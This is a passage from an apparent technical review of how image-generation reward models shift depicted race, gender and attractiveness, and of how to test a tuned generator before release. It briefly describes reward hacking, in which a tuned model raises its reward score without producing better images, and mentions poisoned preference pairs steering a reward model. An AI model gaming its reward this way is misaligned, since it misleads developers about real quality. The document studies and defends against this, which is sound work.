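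### Drift in race and gender

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested whether a higher score changes a person's apparent race or gender when the prompt mentions neither:

1. FLUX.1-dev made three reference images for each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, such as a Black female doctor.
2. A search looked for starting noise from which a one-step generator would produce a similar person, although the prompt said only "photo of a doctor".
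3. ReNO changed that noise to raise the reward score, with the same prompt.
4. A classifier labelled the person's race and gender before and after step 3.

The classifier compares an image's CLIP embedding with the average embeddings of eight groups of real people, who had reported their own race and gender to a research database.

With HPS v2 as the reward, 89.2% of the people first labelled non-White were labelled White after tuning, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People first labelled White nearly always kept that label. Tuning with ImageReward also changed 39% of women into men, and tuning with CLIP changed 26%.

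If a generator usually depicts doctors as White, disturbing the carefully chosen noise might return the picture to that default, regardless of the reward. To test this, the researchers ran the search in reverse, to lower the score. Non-White people then kept their apparent race more often, and with HPS v2 and ImageReward more people changed from another race to Black. A return to the default alone would make people White whether the search raised or lowered the score, so the reward itself must contribute.

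The percentages still need to be interpreted with caution. The classifier relies on CLIP, and HPS v2 is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the search may change the features the classifier measures more than it changes the visible person. All three generators are fast, one-step models trained to imitate slower ones, and that training may have added its own biases. The test also changed noise instead of weights, so 89.2% isn't an estimate of how many people a tuned generator would turn White.

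To look for the cause, the researchers scored sets of generated pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained an unflattering word such as "dishonest". VQAScore, a measure of prompt following, ranked White people above Black people for positive words and below them for negative ones.

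Gender affected reward scores most when the prompt named an occupation. The reward models tended to score men higher in jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women higher in jobs that mostly women do. The effect was weaker in pictures with uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these gave the reward model other evidence that the picture fitted the prompt. A generator tuned on such scores would learn to draw workers of the majority gender more often than labour statistics justify. For example, a reward that scores male pilots even slightly higher favours a male pilot in every comparison, even though some pilots are women.

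### Attractive faces and the wording of the question

Human judgements of faces are also biased. Mannering and colleagues found that people rank the more attractive of two real faces higher even when asked about quality. They also tested how much the wording of the question matters by having their 47 participants rank the images by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference".

To measure the bias, the researchers compared the two real photographs in each set of four faces, which participants had rated for attractiveness out of 100. They subtracted the lower-ranked face's rating from the higher-ranked face's and averaged the differences for each participant. If attractiveness had no connection with the rankings, these averages would be around zero.

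Bias scores were above zero whether the question was about fidelity or aesthetic preference, but they were higher for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Asking about fidelity therefore seems to reduce the bias without removing it. The evidence for the reduction is modest because the study split only 47 people between the two wordings. Participants who took longer also showed less bias, but this could be due to chance.

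Public leaderboards often rank generators by Elo ratings, so Mannering and colleagues also used the votes under both wordings to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, real photographs and generated faces. When the simulation used the less attractive real faces and the more attractive generated ones, the generated faces led by about 124 points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. With the selection reversed, the real photographs led by only 12 points.

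The attractiveness ratings differed by 34 points in one selection and by 10 in the other, which partly explains why the leads differed. The researchers present the result as a sign that leaderboards are vulnerable to distortion, but don't claim to have measured it in any real leaderboard.

### How reward models score attractive faces

To test whether reward models learn the same bias, the researchers edited 100 celebrity portraits. An editing model changed one of 40 attributes at a time, such as hair colour, age or attractiveness, by four different amounts. Seven models then scored the resulting 16,000 images, each paired with the caption "a photo of a face".

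| Model | Learned from people's preferences between images? | Correlation between attractiveness and score | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | yes | 0.68 | attractiveness |
| PickScore | yes | 0.64 | attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | yes | 0.52 | attractiveness |
| MPS | yes | 0.49 | attractiveness |
| ImageReward | yes | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | no | not in the top five | blond hair (0.37) |
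| CLIP | no | not in the top five | heavy makeup (−0.33) |

Several of these reward models started from CLIP, so they probably acquired the bias from preference data. ImageReward had the weakest correlation of the five. Its annotators had instructions that stressed fidelity and had to rate each image before ranking it, which may have drawn their attention away from beauty. More detailed captions reduced the correlation for most models and eliminated it for ImageReward.

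An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also change its age or sharpen the picture. The researchers therefore tested HPSv3 on two collections of real photographs with attractiveness labels. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both, so attractiveness accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the scores. But of the 40 labelled attributes in one collection, attractiveness was the best predictor of the score.

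The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2.1 with AlignProp, and a small generator of celebrity faces on PickScore with DRaFT, for three epochs each. After each epoch, a separate model estimated the attractiveness of 5,000 new faces on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average tended to rise in both runs. The small generator's faces also became younger and more feminine, and many that had been non-White became White. Because both runs changed the models' weights, they partly answer the objection that drift might occur only when a program searches for better noise.

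ReNO provided the clearest example of a reward overriding the prompt. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", 20 rounds of optimisation for HPS v2.1 raised the average predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces from 0.15 to 0.87, and of SDXL-Turbo's from 0.49 to 0.69. The attractiveness model agreed with the labels on only 81% of test photographs, but the increase for PixArt-α is too large to dismiss as measurement error.

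The optimised faces also looked younger. In a smaller test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward instead turned many women into men when the prompt named an occupation. So there is no general drift towards one gender, and a developer has to test the particular reward on the kind of prompts users write.

### Does image fidelity explain the score differences?

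Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, offers a different explanation for some of these score differences. (This Xu isn't the lead author of *ImageReward*.) Comparing pictures of different people is risky, because lighting and composition may differ along with skin colour. Xu instead changed the skin within a single picture:

1. A program located the skin in each of 210 real photographs of faces.
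2. It made the skin lighter or darker by 5, 10 or 15 points on a standard lightness scale and left all other pixels alone.
3. Four scorers rated the seven versions of each photograph with the neutral prompt "a photo".
4. Xu subtracted the score of the original from the score of each altered version.

The LAION predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores to the original picture or versions close to it, and lower scores to versions lightened or darkened further. Xu calls this a fidelity preference, meaning the scorer penalises any departure from the original. A scorer that preferred light skin would give higher scores to the lightened versions and lower scores to the darkened ones.

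Xu altered the same photographs in other ways to check that the penalty was not specific to skin. The table shows the average penalty, so a positive number means that the altered versions scored lower than the originals. The scorers use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Scorer | Lightness of skin | Lightness of everything else | Rotated colours | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
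| LAION aesthetics predictor | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.436 |
| PickScore | 0.088 | 0.108 | 0.095 | −0.354 |
| ImageReward | 0.012 | 0.010 | −0.040 | 0.162 |
| HPS v2 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.004 | −0.013 |

For the LAION predictor and PickScore, changing the background lowered scores about as much as changing the skin, which supports Xu's explanation. But PickScore gave higher scores to blurred pictures, which doesn't fit a preference for fidelity. ImageReward's penalties for the two lightness changes were too small to distinguish from zero, and HPS v2's scores barely moved with any change. Xu therefore claims a fidelity preference only for the LAION predictor and PickScore, a much narrower claim than the title suggests.

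The audit neither confirms nor refutes the findings on race, as Xu writes. Suppose a scorer gives a White man's portrait 6.0 and a comparable portrait of a Black man 5.5, and takes 0.1 off either score if someone lightens or darkens the skin. Xu's method would find a perfect fidelity preference for both portraits but miss the 0.5 gap between them, because it compares each picture only with altered copies of itself. Lightening a Black man's skin by 15 points also leaves his features and hair unchanged, so it doesn't make him look like a White man.

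The studies also found problems in different scorers. HPS v2 and ImageReward caused the strongest drift towards White people, but Xu found no general fidelity preference in either. HPS v2 was the only scorer in Xu's data whose response to skin changes differed reliably between racial groups, although the differences were tiny and each group had only 30 faces.

Xu's results suggest that bias measured on generated images may not appear on real photographs. On 54 faces made by SDXL, the LAION predictor clearly favoured darker skin. The version it scored highest out of four was 26 degrees darker than a random one on a dermatological scale of skin tone, or about one step on a common six-step scale. On real photographs the difference was only 0.2 degrees, towards lighter skin. The matched pictures that Abdel Magid and colleagues scored were also generated, so part of the ranking by race may reflect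 how well a generator draws each group. This is only limited reassurance for a developer tuning a generator, because the reward model scores generated images throughout tuning. If it scores White faces higher in those images, the output will change whatever the reason for the higher scores.

A fidelity preference doesn't explain the attractiveness bias either. A scorer that penalised every edit equally would give faces lower scores whether they were made more or less attractive, so the correlation between attractiveness and score would be close to zero. The correlation for HPS v2.1 was 0.68.

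### Tracing bias from dataset to generator

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces gender and ethnicity bias at each stage from human choices to a tuned generator. The generator makes video, but developers also use the study's reward models for still images.

The researchers began with pairs from HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing, and counted how often people had preferred each. Next, they had reward models score FLUX-generated images of men and women across 42 activities. Finally, they tuned the video generator on each reward and gave it prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". The last column of the table is calculated from the published bias scores.

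| Reward | Choices in its training data | Score for men minus score for women | Men in the generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | | | 90% |
| HPS v2.0 | men preferred in 18 of 26 activities | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPS v2.1 | not published | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | women preferred in 11 of 18 activities | −0.12 | 69% |

Score differences are in standard deviations. The difference for CLIP, from which all three reward models started, was −0.07. HPS v2.0 fits the expected pattern at every stage, from a preference for men in its data to an even larger majority of men in the videos. Tuning on the two rewards that slightly favour women made the videos more balanced.

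The first link is the weakest. If people had no preference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time. The preferred image in a pair may also have been better for reasons unrelated to gender. The link between rewards and videos is stronger, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. HPS v2.1 and PickScore favoured women only a little more than CLIP did, yet tuning on them cut the share of men by 21 to 29 percentage points.

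Combining rewards can reverse the effect of a single reward. Tuning on HPS v2.1 alone led to fewer men being shown, but T2V-Turbo, a video generator whose developers tuned it on HPS v2.1 and two video rewards, showed more men than its base model.

The results on ethnicity are less consistent. White people appear in the largest share of preferred images in both datasets (43% in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic), but this partly depends on how many pictures show White people overall. HPS v2.0 gave White people slightly lower scores than most other groups, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS v2 ranked them highest. The ranking seems to depend on the test images and prompts.

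Cai and colleagues report that tuning on either version of HPS reduced the overrepresentation of White people in the videos. This appears to be an artefact of their measure, which compares each group's share with the share it would have if all the groups that appear were equally common. When some groups disappear, that equal share rises, so White people look less overrepresented. The published figures imply that White people made up about 89% of the videos before tuning, 87% after tuning on HPS v2.0, 93% after HPS v2.1 and 88% after PickScore. Tuning hardly changed their share, but tuning on either version of HPS eliminated Black and East Asian people from videos whose prompts didn't specify an ethnicity.

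### What each remedy leaves untouched

The easiest remedy is to ask raters about fidelity instead of personal preference, and to have them rate or describe each image before ranking it. This reduces the attractiveness bias in new data but can't repair existing datasets. It may also not reduce racial bias. ImageReward was trained on data collected with the most careful instructions and had the weakest attractiveness bias of the five preference models, yet it turned 76.1% of non-White people White in the noise test.

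*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* recommends filtering sexual prompts and images out of preference datasets. This would probably make models tuned with a reward like PickScore less likely to depict people undressed, but it wouldn't affect a preference for attractive people in ordinary pictures.

Balancing the preference data for gender does little to correct a generator that already shows 90% men, because the resulting reward model favors neither gender. Cai and colleagues therefore built a deliberately one-sided dataset of 2.94 million pairs, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing, with the woman always marked as preferred. They added about 538,000 ordinary pairs from HPD v2 and trained a reward model on the mixture. Tuning on this reward lowered the share of men in the videos from 90% to 65%. Reversing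 the labels raised the share to 98%, which is good evidence that the labels cause the change.

The right amount depends on the generator, however, because the same reward would push an already balanced one towards showing mostly women. The reward also scores an image as better for showing a woman, so a developer has to check that it doesn't override prompts that ask for a man. The labels don't cover ethnicity, age or attractiveness. Each would need its own pairs, and covering every combination would quickly become impractical.

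Developers can also correct the score itself. Mannering and colleagues adjust each score S by the predicted attractiveness A of the face:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

where Ŝ is the corrected score and β₀ and β₁ are two numbers fitted on 1,000 images. Suppose β₀ is −2 and β₁ is 0. A face with an attractiveness of 0.9 and a score of 9.0 drops to 7.2, while one with an attractiveness of 0.3 and a score of 8.2 drops only to 7.6 and now ranks higher. The fitting minimises

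‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the original ones. In the second, I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness helps predict its corrected score and is zero when the two are independent. A larger λ removes more of the bias but changes the scores more.

The correction cut the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5. Across 20 combinations of generator and reward model, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. This is a good result for a formula with only two fitted numbers, and it doesn't require retraining the reward model.

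The correction inherits the errors of the attractiveness model, which was trained on ratings from particular groups of people. It also targets only attractiveness, so the score keeps any bonus for youth or White skin that attractiveness doesn't explain. A developer would have to switch the correction off when the user asks for an attractive person. The published test applied the correction to finished images. If a generator were tuned on the corrected score, it could raise its score by making faces that the attractiveness model underrates, because the formula subtracts points for predicted attractiveness.

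A developer can add a separate safety reward to reduce over-sexualisation. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) tunes a generator this way and concentrates the changes on the problem regions of an image. Its sample results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and an internal model. A correction limited to a region can clothe a person who shouldn't be undressed, but it doesn't change how often the generator shows a young White woman.

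## Testing a tuned model before release

Reward hacking, overridden prompts and biased depictions of people can all appear while the reward score is still rising, so a developer needs other tests to decide whether a tuned generator is ready for release. A sensible order is:

1. People compare the tuned model with the reference model without knowing which is which.
2. Automatic measures that played no part in training score both models.
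3. Checklists test prompt following, and repeated generation from the same prompt tests variety.
4. Ordinary and risky prompts test for harmful images, and harmless prompts that sound risky test for over-blocking.
5. Matched prompts test whether results depend on the person described.
6. The developer picks a checkpoint (a version saved during training) and tests it again on new prompts.

### Blind comparison with the reference model

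Both models should receive the same new prompts, with the same image size and settings, and a program should show the judge the two images in random order. If the finished service expands users' prompts automatically, both models should get the expanded version, but the judge should see the user's original prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) follows this procedure with 1,000 prompts and has every pair judged twice, with the order reversed the second time. Its judge is a language model, so a developer who copies the procedure still needs human judges.

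The people who evaluate a tuned generator before release should not be the ones who labelled its training data. The generator was tuned to match the labellers' preferences, so their approval would mainly confirm that the training worked. A new group that resembles the intended users can show whether other people also see an improvement.

Each quality needs its own question, such as which image looks better, which looks more like a photograph and which matches the prompt more closely. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), people and multimodal models also judge several qualities of the same images, which helps show where the models' judgement differs from people's. For harm, judges should mark each image as acceptable or not.

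Testing a tuned model on one image per prompt is not enough, because its ranking against other models can change with the starting noise. For *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), people ranked six tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompt following. The version tuned on feedback from Google's Gemini Ultra narrowly came first when all six used the same starting noise, but the version tuned on HPS v2.1 came first when the noise was random.

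The developer should also keep close comparisons in the results. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) dropped pairs on which three annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, and kept about half. This makes sense for a benchmark, which needs clear right answers, but dropping close comparisons would exaggerate the difference between two generators. Suppose the tuned model clearly wins 60 comparisons, the reference model clearly wins 40, and 300 are close and split evenly. The tuned model's win rate is 60% without the close comparisons and 52.5% with them.

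### How many comparisons are enough

For a win rate p from n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 comparisons and a win rate of 55%, the margin of error is 4.9 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50.1% to 59.9%, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. If people prefer the tuned model 55% of the time, a test with 400 comparisons has only about a 50% chance of detecting that preference. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 780 comparisons.

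These figures assume independent comparisons. If ten people judge the same pair of images, their answers will be similar, because they all see the same lucky or unlucky result. For m judgements per pair with a correlation of ρ between them, n judgements are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 40 pairs, ten judges each and a correlation of 0.2, the 400 judgements are worth about 143, and the margin grows to 8 points. Adding prompts therefore usually helps more than adding judges.

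Asking several questions increases the risk of a false positive. With four independent questions and no real difference between the models, the chance that at least one result looks significant at the 5% level is about 19%. The developer should decide beforehand which question matters most or require stronger evidence for each. A win rate only compares the two models, so it can't show that either is good enough to release.

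### Scores that training did not target

Automatic scorers can check thousands of images that people don't have time to review. The training reward is of little use for this because the tuned model may have learned to score well on it without producing better images, a problem known as reward hacking.

Testing with a different reward model from the one used for tuning isn't necessarily an independent check. PickScore and HPSv3 were both trained on data from Pick-a-Pic, many older reward models started from CLIP, and annotators for different datasets share some biases. In an example from Mannering and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) made an attractive face, and GPT-Image-2 (2026) made an unattractive one with a similar structure. ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2.1 and MPS all gave the older model's face a higher score, despite its visible faults.

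The formula for judges also applies to scorers. If the errors of four scorers have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the four together provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent scorers. Their agreement is then weak evidence, and averaging their scores won't remove a bias they share.

It's better to add measures that work differently, such as an object detector for prompt following, though these can still miss the fault in question. Hong and colleagues found that MANIQA and DeQA, two measures of technical quality, scored the clean image above the malformed one in only 39% and 51% of their test pairs. Developers should therefore try each scorer on a few hundred human-labelled pairs before relying on it. A study has also found that corrupted preference pairs can steer a reward model, so developers need to check where their data comes from.

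### How reliable automated judges are

Many developers now use a general vision-language model as a judge. MJ-Bench tested 21 judges, including such models and older scorers, on pairs of images where the better one was known. The pairs for prompt following came from existing preference datasets. For safety, MJ-Bench paired harmful images with harmless versions, for example by painting clothes over nudity. For visible defects, it paired clean images with blurred or distorted copies.

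The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The first number in each cell leaves out ties, and the second counts them as errors.

| Judge | Prompt following | Safety | Visible defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 / 61.5 | 100.0 / 35.3 | 98.7 / 97.6 |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0 / 67.2 | 95.1 / 13.1 | 96.7 / 55.7 |
| HPS v2.1 | 70.1 / 47.3 | 41.3 / 18.8 | 93.5 / 67.3 |
| PickScore | 64.6 / 58.8 | 42.2 / 37.2 | 89.6 / 83.8 |
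| LAION aesthetics predictor | 52.7 / 32.4 | 53.6 / 27.0 | 92.5 / 69.6 |

HPS v2.1 and PickScore scored the harmful image higher more often than the harmless one, so neither should serve as a safety test. When GPT-4o scored the two images differently, it always scored the harmless one higher, but it gave both the same score in roughly two thirds of cases. Its 100% accuracy excludes these ties, so that figure alone greatly overstates how much harm it detects.

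The high scores on defects should also be treated with caution. The LAION predictor was right about 92.5% of these artificially damaged images but did worse than chance on Hong and colleagues' pairs, which contained a generator's own mistakes. Blur is apparently much easier to detect than an extra limb. The prompt-following test may favour PickScore and HPS v2.1, because some of its pairs come from their training datasets.

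Some judges depend heavily on the order of the images. When the image that matched the prompt came first, InternVL-Chat, an open model, chose it 75.8% of the time, but when that image came second, the model chose it 34.8% of the time. Testers should therefore show the judge each pair in both orders. The later version by Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) extends MJ-Bench from four areas to six and reaches the same main conclusions.

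*Multimodal RewardBench 2* tests newer judges on images from newer generators. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs, each judged by three professional annotators who didn't know which model had made each image.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |

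The researchers removed pairs on which nine automated judges almost all agreed, so these figures are lower than they would be on ordinary pairs. People agreed with each other on 95.3% of the image-generation pairs, but this isn't a fair comparison because the researchers kept only pairs on which people largely agreed. Results also vary with the type of prompt. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), agreement was only 47% to 66% on prompts from WISE, where the generator has to work out what the prompt means.

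When judging pairs, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of those from different generators but only 70.4% of those from the same one. The lower figure is probably the better guide for testing a tuned model against its reference model, because the two are closely related. If a judge with 70.4% agreement makes its mistakes at random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 0.6 × 0.704 + 0.4 × 0.296, or about 54%. Random mistakes therefore make real improvements harder to detect. Running more comparisons can make up for random mistakes, but not for a consistent bias.

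Hu and colleagues conclude that human evaluation remains essential. Judges released since may do better, but developers should test them the same way. The benchmark doesn't cover safety or bias, so a good result on it provides little information about either.

### Prompt following and variety

Automated judges are more reliable when the question is narrow. For example, a prompt for two red cups to the left of a lamp becomes four questions: whether there are two cups, whether they are red, whether there is a lamp and whether the cups are on its left. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) gives the judge one yes-or-no question at a time, so that one answer can't influence the next.

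*RubricRL* (2025) tested this kind of grading on 100 prompts with ten checks each. GPT-o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with people in 94.8% of cases. This is far higher than any judge's agreement with people's overall preferences in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a judge can do well on a checklist by mostly answering yes. If images meet 90% of the requirements, a judge that always answers yes is right 90% of the time. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* therefore uses balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on requirements that are met and its accuracy on those that aren't. The judge that always answers yes would score 50%.

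A checklist can't show whether an image conveys the right mood, so people should also review images generated from prompts that ask for dark, blurred or otherwise unpopular styles. To check variety, the developer generates perhaps ten images per prompt with both the tuned model and the reference model, then compares the average distance between images in each set.

### Harmful images and blocked requests

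Testing with ordinary prompts measures how often users would get harmful images without asking for them. If 1,000 such prompts produce no harmful images, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a million prompts would produce about 3,000 harmful images, so even a perfect result on a test of this size doesn't rule out a serious problem.

Risky prompts produce more failures, which makes models easier to compare. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides 2,669 test prompts: 1,787 for toxicity, 646 for privacy and 236 for fairness. The toxicity prompts cover sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing content. The privacy prompts cover public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. The main metric for both is the safety rate, the share of images without harmful or private content.

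Fifteen models from before 2025 had toxicity safety rates between 36.3% and 82.6%. SDXL had the highest rate, but its faster version, SDXL-Turbo, reached only 51.1%, and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium reached 60.0%. A developer therefore can't assume that an updated or faster version is as safe as the model before it.

The safety rates come from ImageGuard, a detector that the researchers trained on their own dataset of 68,000 human-labelled images. On their toxicity test, ImageGuard had an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.779, compared with 0.470 for GPT-4o. The comparison favours ImageGuard because the test also required each model to name the right category in the researchers' own scheme. On three outside datasets, ImageGuard scored between 0.68 and 0.70. A small difference in safety rate may therefore come from the detector's errors, so human reviewers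 should check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged images.

*OVERT* tests for over-blocking by comparing a model's refusals of harmless prompts that sound risky with its responses to harmful ones. A response to a harmful prompt counts as safe if it is a refusal or an image that at least two of three vision-language models classify as harmless.

| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
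|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, for developers | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Services that blocked more harm generally also refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But the developers' version of DALL-E 3 blocked more harm and refused fewer harmless prompts than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. The large difference between the two versions of DALL-E 3 probably comes from their filters, so a company should test the complete service as well as the generator.

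Rewriting the prompts reduced refusals but often changed the request. For prompts about illegal activities, only 44.0% of the rewritten versions kept the original meaning. The test counts only missing or blacked-out images as refusals, so people have to check whether a tuned generator has left out part of the request. The prompts are also machine-written, so adding borderline requests from real users is useful.

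### Matched prompts about people

The 236 fairness prompts in *T2ISafety* describe people neutrally, to test whom a generator shows when the prompt doesn't specify. For n groups with shares P, the measure is

D = 1 − H(P)/log n, with H(P) = −Σ P log P

D is 0 when all groups are equally common and 1 when only one appears. With two genders, a split of 60% to 40% gives about 0.03 and a split of 90% to 10% gives about 0.53. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.008 for gender, equivalent to about 55% to 45%, but 0.204 for race. PixArt-α scored 0.833 for race. With the five groups that Li and colleagues use, that is equivalent to showing one group 95% of the time and splitting the rest equally among the other four. D doesn't measure which group dominates, and equal shares are only one idea of fairness.

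Matched prompts describe the same scene and change only the person, for example "a man riding a bike" and "a woman riding a bike". The developer generates both images from the same starting noise and compares them for sexualisation, prompt following and visible defects. Suppose that in 200 such pairs, only the woman's image is flagged as sexual in 18 cases and only the man's in 6. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The developer should also run the test on the reference model, because otherwise they can't tell whether tuning caused the difference.

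The judge may be biased too. MJ-Bench tested this by showing judges pictures of different people in the same occupation. PickScore gave nearly equal scores in 31.0% of pairs, compared with 79.0% for GPT-4 Vision. LLaVA-1.5-7b, a small open model, had the highest figure, 83.7%, but did little better than guessing on the other three tests. A judge that hardly distinguishes between images will look fair, so this measure is useful only for judges that are also accurate.

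### Choosing a checkpoint

The tests will often favour different checkpoints. The numbers in this table are invented. Each win rate comes from 400 comparisons with the reference model, and the rates for prompts and harm each come from 1,000 prompts.

| Training steps | Aesthetics win rate | Realism win rate | Prompts followed | Variety (reference = 100) | Harmful images from risky prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
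| 0 (reference) | | | 84% | 100 | 12% |
| 200 | 54% | 53% | 85% | 97 | 8% |
| 400 | 60% | 55% | 84% | 92 | 4% |
| 600 | 66% | 49% | 82% | 81 | 4% |
| 800 | 71% | 42% | 76% | 63 | 7% |

A developer who looked only at aesthetics would release the last checkpoint, which is less realistic and worse at following prompts than the original. Averaging the two win rates doesn't decide between the checkpoints at steps 400 and 600, since both get 57.5%.

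It's better to set minimum requirements before seeing the results. Suppose the developer allows at most 6% harmful images, a loss of no more than 4 points in prompt following and a variety score of at least 85. Step 200 fails on harm, step 600 on variety and step 800 on all three, which leaves only step 400. Its harm rate has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so even the upper end of the range, 5.2%, is within the limit. If several checkpoints had passed, the developer could have chosen among them by aesthetics and realism.

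The chosen checkpoint then needs another test on new prompts, because picking the best of several results favours lucky ones. If four checkpoints all had a true win rate of 52%, the highest win rate from four separate tests of 400 comparisons each would average about 54.6%. If no checkpoint meets the requirements, the developer can weaken the adapter or change the training data and repeat the tests, but lowering the requirements to fit the results would defeat their purpose.
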